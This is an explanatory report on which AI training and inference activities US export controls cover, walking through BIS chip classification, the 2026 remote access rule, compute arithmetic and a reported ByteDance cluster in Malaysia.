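# Which AI Training and Inference Activities Export Controls Cover

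## Training, inference and what a computing rule can count

Export controls require a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS has applied them since October 2022 to the chips that do most of the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, and since 19 November 2026 to computing power that data centers abroad rent to Chinese companies. Anyone who sells or rents out such chips has to know what the rules measure. It could be the chip, the amount of computing power rented, the arithmetic spent on a particular model, or the purpose of the work, and a job that one measure covers can fall outside another.

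In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. US rules barred the sale of these chips to China, so ByteDance would rent them. Aolani Cloud would own and operate the cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, and ByteDance wanted to use it for research and development and to serve customers outside China, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

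Nvidia saw no legal obstacle. Tom's Hardware explained that the rules then in force mainly governed where the chips went, not where anyone used their computing power. BIS has since taken the position that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicted that this would surprise many companies in the region. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reported that Aolani signed letters of intent in October 2026 for another 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, which would bring its planned total there to up to 580 megawatts. BIS released its new rule four weeks later.

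ByteDance could use the same racks in such a cluster to train a new model, run a finished model to answer customers' requests, or have a finished model write text for training the next one.

### How a model is trained and run

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. BIS described how developers make one in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced and has now rescinded. Developers first design the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of these operations, and write it as code. At that stage the outputs are close to meaningless. Developers then train the model by feeding in large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each operation contributes to the result.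 The weights are what the developer has paid for, since architectures and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while a new set of weights requires a new training run.

Model weights are numbers, so they are easy to move across borders, and a Chinese developer can train a model abroad without bringing any chips into China. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

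Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. A language model processes a request as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats, so a long answer takes many passes through the network.

### Six operations per token, or two

Training and inference are both measured in operations, or FLOP. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. FLOP/s means operations per second, a rate that is easy to confuse in print with the total.

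Training takes about 6 operations per parameter (weight) per token, and inference takes about 2. Both rules of thumb come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how language models improve with size, data and computing.

The 2 comes from how a model uses a weight: it multiplies the weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition. Training needs this forward pass too, and after it a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide, derives the cost. For each matrix multiplication on the way forward there are two of the same size on the way back. One finds how the error changes with the weights, and the other how it changes with the inputs, which the preceding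 layer needs for its own calculation. At 2 operations each, the backward pass costs 4, and 2 plus 4 is 6. In symbols, with N parameters:

- training on D tokens ≈ 6 × N × D operations
- processing T tokens in use ≈ 2 × N × T operations

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it later processes. It would have to process 30 trillion tokens, three times its training data, before inference had used as much computing as training. Busy services can reach that total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of training to inference computing of about 1 to 4 and anticipates a further shift toward inference.

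The rules of thumb leave out the work a language model does to compare each token with the others in its context, which grows with the length of the text. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that this work dominates training at around 64,000 tokens for a large model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that omitting the parameters that turn tokens into numbers can bias the estimate for small models, though it arrives at the same factor of 2 for large ones. These corrections are modest when a law sets its threshold in powers of ten. The error can be larger for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few. For these models, N should be the number of parameters a token actually uses, because using the total can overstate the work several times over.

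### Why the same chips do both

The forward pass uses the same matrix multiplications in training and inference, so a chip that does them fast is useful for both. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, documentation for Google's AI chips, covers training and serving on a single architecture.

Training and inference differ most in how much memory they need. In training, the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 64-layer model that takes in 4 million tokens at a time, which would need about 84 terabytes to store all of these results. In practice, developers store some and recompute the rest. Running a model of the same depth and width on a text of about 8,000 tokens takes about 8 gigabytes on top of the weights. This is one reason training needs large clusters of closely linked chips, while a company can split inference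 into many separate jobs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to police AI through its chips, reports that monitors can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of computation, but warns that this may get harder as the two converge. A law that treats them differently therefore relies on a distinction that engineers may be unable to draw in a few years.

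### Test-time computation, synthetic data and distillation

Some common practices already complicate the distinction between training and inference. Test-time computation is extra inference used to get a better answer on one task, such as through longer reasoning or many attempts. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* describes the change in use behind it: people now ask models to reason at length about complex problems and place them in agentic loops, where a model acts, takes in the result and acts again. The invented model above uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a single answer of 1,000 tokens. If it writes a hundred drafts of 10,000 tokens each and submits the best, it uses a thousand times as many operations, while its training compute stays the same.

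Synthetic data is training data that a model produced through inference. Distillation is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Inference can take most of the operations in distillation. For example, if a teacher with 1 trillion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens and a student with 100 billion parameters trains on them once, writing the tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations and training the student takes 6 × 10²³. Counting only the student's training would leave out more than three quarters of the total.

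### The US rules and their vocabulary

BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. Several license requirements can apply at once.

Controls on AI chips depend heavily on who the customer is. The EAR single out companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review counts China, Russia, Iran and 19 others on that list. Here, "restricted customer" means any such company. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance is a restricted customer because its parent is Chinese.

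Several duties also depend on what the seller knows. "Knowledge" under the EAR means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability, so a seller with every reason to expect a Chinese tenant can't avoid these duties by not asking. Identifying the users can still be hard. The Straits Times reported in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that, days after the new rule took effect, Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details from data center operators about their customers in China. An analyst told the newspaper that companies that provide only the physical infrastructure may know little about who uses the machines.

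The 2026 rule also uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", where earlier rules use "AI". President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, the date on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official documents but does not require them to change earlier regulations, as the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines SI as the same technologies that the existing statutory definition of AI covers. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an advanced AI chip, with no higher capability requirement.

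According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS issued its first controls on these chips on 7 October 2022 and amended them on 17 October 2023. In December 2024 it published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). It issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) a day later. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and in January 2026 it published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

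### Four things a rule can count

The chip is the oldest of these units and the easiest to check. A control on chips restricts both training and inference, since both need the hardware, but it misses customers who rent the hardware elsewhere. Such rentals grew as the controls tightened. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of advanced US AI chips while Chinese companies lost the ability to buy them.

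In the remote access rule, BIS began to count the computing power supplied. A seller now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center abroad that gives restricted customers access to more than a set amount of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chips' peak speed. National Law Review estimates that 334 B200 chips exceed that amount, and the cluster that ByteDance reportedly planned to use had about a hundred times as many. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the control also covers access through an intermediary, and chips already in place if their use changes.

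A count of this kind covers both training and inference, and BIS wrote that it had in mind computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models. It misses a customer who stays under the limit by running a slower cluster for longer. A cluster doing 10¹⁹ operations per second reaches a total of 10²⁵ operations in less than twelve days, and one with a tenth of the speed takes less than four months.

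That total is the figure in the EU's AI Act, which, like some other laws, counts the operations used to train a model. Such a count covers a large training run on any hardware and at any pace, but not what happens after the weights are finished. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute governance as currently practised as "a governance of training", and cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways for a developer to get around a training threshold, one of which is to use an unusually large amount of compute for inference. The description fits the European thresholds well but US chip controls badly, because US controls restrict a chip regardless of what it is used to compute.

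A rule can also depend on the purpose of the work. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers that training models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The remote access rule uses purpose to grant an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. The exemption matters in Malaysia, where the damage might be uneven because the country also hosts social media and e-commerce applications, industry sources told The Straits Times for *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A purpose test can restrict a small but dangerous job while allowing a large harmless one. It misses any purpose that the customer hides or later changes, and a general-purpose model can switch from writing advertisements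 to planning cyberattacks with no change to its weights.

Which of ByteDance's activities in Malaysia are covered depends heavily on what the rule measures. Controls on chips or computing power do not distinguish between training a model, serving it and using it to generate data. A count of training operations covers training if the run is large enough, but not serving. Whether it covers generating data is unclear until the law defines what counts as training. A control based on purpose could apply to all three activities. Now that the AI Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights are gone, the EAR rely mainly on the chip, the computing power and the purpose.

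## Finding which rule applies

A supplier can settle some facts from its own records, such as which chip it is selling and where it will ship it. Other facts, such as who will rent the machines in two years' time, depend on what its customers disclose. A compliance officer therefore does best to start with the hardware and work toward its use:

1. Are the chips, or the servers that contain them, on the US list of advanced computing items?
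2. Will they leave the United States?
3. Which country will they go to, or move within?
4. Is a restricted customer buying them, or will one use most of the data center's computing power?
5. How much computing power will the data center give all its restricted customers together?
6. Does the supplier know of a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence?
7. Has any of these answers changed since delivery?

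A company that doesn't need a license under one rule may still need one under another. For example, an American cloud company can usually receive chips in Malaysia without a destination license, but it needs a license if it then rents enough of them to ByteDance.

| Route | What triggers it | Training or inference? |
|---|---|---|
| General destination license (§ 742.6) | Listed items go to, or move within, a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, with exceptions for some partners | Neither |
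| Five-country license (§ 742.6) | Listed items go to, or move within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the supplier reports monthly | Neither |
| United Arab Emirates license | Listed items go to, or move within, the UAE, unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list | Neither |
| Items "for an entity" (§ 744.23(a)(3)) | Hardware goes to any foreign country for a restricted customer. BIS includes a customer that uses more than 50 percent of a data center's compute | Neither |
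| Data center control (§ 744.24) | The supplier knows that a foreign data center gives, or will give, restricted customers more than 12 million aggregate TPP | Neither, if the customer rents directly. Training models for a restricted customer, or supplying it with models, can count as indirect access |
| Weapons and military-intelligence catch-all (part 744) | The supplier, or a US person providing support, knows of such a use | Neither in the underlying rules. BIS's 2025 policy statement discusses only training |

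### Where the chips are going

The EAR list countries in Group D:1 for national security concerns, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for arms embargoes. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a country in any of these groups unless it also belongs to A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. BIS kept enforcing this requirement after it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement in May 2025. The remote access rule restores the country-group requirement to the text of the regulations, as Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

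BIS can still approve some exports that require a license. In January 2026 it moved license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on a technology vendor's blog. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a supplier may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen remote users, so BIS was already concerned about the renting out of computing power from chips it allowed into China. Few of these chips may now be arriving, since Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s there, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

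The remote access rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. BIS decides license applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers how well the country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement. The license requirement also applies to transfers within these countries, so a Malaysian operator that sells its servers to another Malaysian company may need a license.

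Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license if the supplier reports to BIS each month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination and any further end users. It does not have to describe what the chips will compute.

In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of Groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, but kept the license requirement for advanced chips, except for approved entities. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* lists these as UAE government agencies, eight American companies including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Emirati companies G42 and Core42. State-owned corporations do not qualify as government agencies. According to Mondaq, the exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list, and G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April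 2027 unless BIS acts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) presents the UAE license requirement as new in November, although the July rule already contained it.

None of these license requirements depends on how the chip will be used, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes of the five-country requirement. A supplier needs the same license to supply a company in Jakarta with a listed server whether the server will run a hospital's chatbot or train a new model.

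### Who the chips are for

A supplier that doesn't need a license for the destination may still need one under § 744.23(a)(3), which requires a license to send advanced computing hardware to any foreign country if the shipment is "for an entity" that counts as a restricted customer. The provision dates from October 2023, when BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on 17 November. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary had ordered Nvidia chips for its own building in 2024, the supplier would have needed a license under any reading of "for an entity".

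Rentals are harder because the data center operator buys and keeps the chips. In the preamble to the remote access rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS wrote that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments in which the restricted company is the recipient or end user. On this reading, a chip is also "for" a company that bought it directly or indirectly, or that is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center's computing capacity. "Primary" means more than 50 percent of total compute.

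A supplier has to check both the 50 percent test and the new data center control, because either can apply without the other. The 50 percent test depends on the customer's share of the data center's compute, and the new control depends on the total compute supplied to the customer. A data center that rents all of its 400 Nvidia H100 chips to one Chinese company supplies about 6.3 million TPP, by National Law Review's figures for each chip. That is roughly half the § 744.24 threshold, but the customer uses all the compute. A data center with 10,000 B200s that rents a tenth of them to the same company supplies 36 million TPP, three times the threshold, but the customer's share is far below 50 percent.

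A customer's share can be hard to measure because the customer might use 60 percent of the machines one month and 30 percent the next, or reserve capacity and leave it idle. In the passage that Holland & Knight quote, BIS does not give a period for measuring the share or explain how to treat idle capacity. It also does not distinguish between training and inference, so a tenant that uses 60 percent of a data center to answer customers' questions is as much its primary user as one that trains models there.

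### How much the data center supplies

A data center operator can't avoid the 12 million TPP threshold in § 744.24 by splitting the work among linked data centers. According to National Law Review, no license exceptions apply, but BIS excludes commercial recommender systems from the requirement.

WilmerHale points out that the § 744.24 control has no exception for data centers that US-headquartered companies operate. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore qualify for the exclusion from the five-country license and still need a license under § 744.24 because of its tenants.

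The control can also apply after delivery. The EAR treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", even if nobody moves the item. If an operator starts with Japanese tenants and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a license. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients about this requirement, as Jones Day explained in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a license for particular items, customers or destinations.

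Data centers that supplied restricted customers at this level before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. An operator that misses the deadline could have trouble buying its next chips, but it is less clear whether it would break the law by continuing to serve an old customer.

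Aolani's cluster for ByteDance could fall under several of these rules. Aolani is a Singapore firm, so a supplier now needs a destination license to send it chips in Malaysia. ByteDance would presumably be the main user, so § 744.23(a)(3) would apply under BIS's interpretation. The cluster is also far above the § 744.24 threshold.

### What the work is for

The catch-all controls in part 744 of the EAR depend on what someone will do with an item, and they can cover goods that appear on no control list. They apply to uses involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or missiles, and to military-intelligence uses and users. Some also restrict what "US persons", a term that includes American citizens and companies, may do to support such work.

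On 13 May 2025 BIS explained how these controls might apply to AI in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). It presented the statement as an update to earlier advisory opinions. BIS had determined, it wrote, that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in D:5 countries or Macau. It listed three kinds of activity that may need a license:

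- supplying advanced chips or equipment to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, while knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country;
- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud provider already has, while knowing that the new user will train AI models for such a party;
- providing any support, or performing any contract, service or employment, as a US person, while knowing that this will serve or may assist the training of AI models for such a party.

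In all three cases, the activity may trigger the catch-all controls only if there is also knowledge that the model itself will have a weapons or military-intelligence use or user. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not meet this condition. But BIS warned companies not to "self-blind", so a supplier that learns its customer will train a large model for an unidentified Chinese client has reason to ask more questions before shipping.

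BIS could also add a foreign company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, for training models that could support these uses. BIS wrote that it might do so even if the company had not violated the EAR. This threat may matter more than a fine to a cloud provider that depends on American chips.

The statement does not mention inference. Its title refers to items "Used to Train AI Models", and a footnote defines training, much as the AI Diffusion Rule did, as a process that improves the model's performance. Running a finished model does not fit that definition. BIS's press release of the same day was broader, describing the guidance as a warning about letting Chinese AI models use US chips for "training and inference".

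The difference between the press release and the statement matters less than it seems. A press release cannot widen a regulation, so this one does not create a license requirement for all Chinese inference. The statement doesn't mention inference, but that doesn't create an exemption, because the military-intelligence control applies to any item subject to the EAR, whatever computation the item performs. A supplier that knows its chips will run a finished model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency should expect to need a license, even though BIS's three examples all concern training.

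### Did the 2023 rule already cover rentals?

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). "The service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR," BIS wrote in a passage that WilmerHale quotes. BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user, who receives only the results of the computation.

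If BIS is right about the 2023 rule, and § 744.23(a)(3) has always covered a customer using more than half of a data center's compute, some suppliers have been breaking the law for up to three years while relying on advice they took to mean the opposite. BIS advised those in violation to report their own breaches by submitting a voluntary self-disclosure.

Its reasoning rests on the word "for". The regulation covers shipments *for* a restricted company as well as shipments *to* one, and a chip can be for a company that never takes delivery of it. If a Chinese company pays a contractor to buy chips and install them in a Malaysian building for the company's exclusive use, it would be odd to conclude that the chips are for the contractor. This reading is also compatible with the 2009 opinion, which concerned the rental service. § 744.23(a)(3) instead requires a license for shipping the hardware,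 which is an export under any interpretation.

The argument weakens when the Chinese company is one tenant among several. Suppose an operator buys chips for general use, and a Chinese customer's share grows from 20 percent to 55 percent a year later. When the chips shipped, nobody could have said they were for that customer. BIS would have to treat the later growth as a new transfer, and few operators in 2024 would have guessed that selling more hours to an existing customer could count as a transfer.

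Law firms have raised several objections. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention delivering computing power as a service, and treats BIS's position as retroactive. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". Wiley argues that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing such access before the new rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the old rules "arguably did not prevent" it. These firms advise companies that might have to disclose violations, so they have an interest in the narrower reading, but their complaint about notice is serious.

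BIS's statements support them. In May 2025, BIS addressed almost exactly this case, in which a supplier sends chips to a foreign cloud provider that will train models for Chinese companies. It cited only the catch-all controls, which require a weapons or military-intelligence use. If a license had already been necessary whenever the Chinese customer was the main user, this was an obvious place to mention it. The omission doesn't prove that BIS read the 2023 rule differently at the time, since BIS did not claim that the statement covered every control. But a company that relied on the statement would have a reasonable defense.

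WilmerHale questions whether Congress has given BIS the power to regulate remote access at all. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which deals with exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, but WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to regulate a service that non-US persons provide. It also points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority. That support makes it harder for BIS to present the new control as merely "a logical extension of existing controls", as it does in the preamble. It is not an admission that BIS lacked the power, though, because an agency can want Congress to confirm a power it already has.

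The answer may differ between parts of the rule. Licensing a new shipment of chips because of who will use them is close to what BIS has always done. Requiring a Malaysian operator to get a license because it has accepted another tenant, when no chips move, is much closer to regulating the rental itself. If a challenge succeeds, it will probably be against this second requirement.

The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's position, but WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026 that it had not been enacted. Introl reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defense legislation. Eastland names them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Unless the Remote Access Security Act passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will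 have to reintroduce it.

The executive branch may not be united either. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and BIS could still change its interpretation.

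Until then, a supplier planning a new sale has little to gain from the narrower interpretation. If a restricted customer will use most of a large data center, § 744.24 now requires a license regardless of what the 2023 rule meant. The dispute mostly affects sales before 19 November 2026 and small data centers under the new threshold.

### Chips that stay in the United States

A Chinese company that can no longer rent a large cluster in Malaysia might be able to rent one in Virginia. As National Law Review explains, § 744.24 does not cover chips in an American data center because they have not gone abroad. For the same reason, the destination licenses and § 744.23(a)(3) do not apply to them. Because the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights is gone, the customer could also take the finished model home without a license under that control.

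The weapons and military-intelligence controls still apply. BIS's third example in the May 2025 statement covers services by US persons even if no chip leaves the country. On that wording, an American cloud provider could need a license to rent out machines in Virginia, but only if it knew that the customer was training a model for military intelligence. No US export rule requires the provider to find this out through the checks that § 744.24 requires for foreign data centers.

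In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make such customers more visible. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model with capabilities that could help in malicious cyber activity. The proposal would not have required a license, and the reporting duty covered only training. Under this rule, a provider would not have had to report a foreign customer for running a finished model, even on thousands of chips.

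The reporting duty rested on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021. No final rule appears to have followed, and a later bill suggests that members of Congress saw a gap. On 26 June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer argued that companies needed legal clarity to make such reports. A voluntary system is much weaker than the 2024 proposal, because a provider that chooses not to examine a large customer closely would have nothing to report.

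This creates odd incentives. A restricted customer needs no § 744.24 license for computing power inside the United States, however much it rents, while renting a similar cluster in a friendly country may require one. One argument for this difference is that American authorities can search a data center in Virginia and order its operator to hand over records, which is much harder to do in Johor. Those powers help an investigation once officials suspect something, but they do little to stop a training run that nobody has reported.

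### Other governments

The United States appears to be the only country that requires a license to supply computing power based on who uses it. Other governments restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The EU's training threshold is part of a law that regulates AI placed on the European market and does not control exports.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help officials notice missing chips or a data center that used far more electricity than its declared hardware needed. Officials still could not tell from them who was renting the chips, or whether the tenant was training a model or running one.

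The US government wants its partners to do more to stop evasion. In the remote access rule, BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a move to a less favorable country group. A government in Southeast Asia could therefore have good reason to start policing its data centers' tenants, even if its own law doesn't consider where those tenants are headquartered.

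## Classifying the chip

Most US license requirements for AI hardware apply only to items on the control list, so a supplier has to classify its chip first. AI processors come under entry 3A090, which sets limits on how fast a chip does arithmetic. These limits fit training well, because training is mostly arithmetic. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, and 3A090 sets no limit on that for processors.

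### How BIS scores a chip

BIS defines a chip's TPP as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for computations that multiply two numbers and add a third. The industry counts each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the supplier adds up their scores.

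Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed and gets the same score. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Nvidia also advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, but only for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. TPP uses the speed without skipping, so a supplier who used the larger figure would get double the correct score.

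Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern chips, count toward the area. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
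|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 3A090.a limit. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Gaming cards at or above that level are controlled, but a license exception may cover them. A license exception may also cover data center chips in 3A090.b. Computers that contain a 3A090.a chip fall under a matching entry, 4A090.

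BIS adopted these tests in October 2023. The 2022 version had also used interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS replaced it with performance density, as Mondaq explained. Interconnect speed matters most in training, where thousands of chips constantly share results. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 limits by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but much the same arithmetic speed. Performance density addresses another way around the rules, buying many small chips and connecting them. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is on the list if its die measures 270 square millimeters or less.

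The tests still apply to one chip at a time. A server with eight chips, each with a TPP of 2,300, has more combined TPP than an H100, but it stays off the list if each chip's performance density is below 3.2. BIS adds chips together only when it measures the computing power that a data center supplies.

A factory that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. Under the 2025 rules, it could overcome this presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from an approved or authorized designer. Under certain packaging conditions, it could instead attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The remote access rule narrowed these options. Holland & Knight points out that designers headquartered in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has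 already approved them individually.

### Why memory matters more for inference

Training speed follows TPP closely. The hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed would finish in about 88 days. A thousand H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, would need about 587 days. Arithmetic is the bottleneck because training processes many tokens at once, so the chip can use each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens.

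A model writing a reply generates tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, the chip has to read all the model's weights for every token, and it performs only about two operations with each weight. So its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from memory per second.

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth. The first four rows below follow from the chips' published specifications, and the last two are rough calculations for a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each.

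| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second | 4.0 terabytes per second |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Time to read all the weights once | 21 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Time for one token's arithmetic | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |

On both chips, reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. When serving one user, the H20 could generate about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48.

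The result changes when a service is busy, because the chip can read the weights once and use them to generate the next token for many users. In this simplified example, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, its slow arithmetic limits its output, and at 300 requests the H100 would produce more than six times as many tokens.

The chip also has to read the stored context of each request. Users don't share this context, so memory bandwidth stays important for long conversations and long chains of reasoning. Processing a user's prompt is more like training, since the chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together. A company with both chips could use H100s to process prompts and H20s to write the replies. A chip with a low TPP is therefore a poor choice for training and an expensive one for serving short answers to huge numbers of people, but it can still run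 an advanced model well.

### The H20 and the controls on memory

Nvidia developed the H20 specifically for the Chinese market under the earlier restrictions, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 limit. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is also on the list if its performance density is 3.2 or more. The H20's density is 2.9 because it has the H100's large die but much less arithmetic speed.

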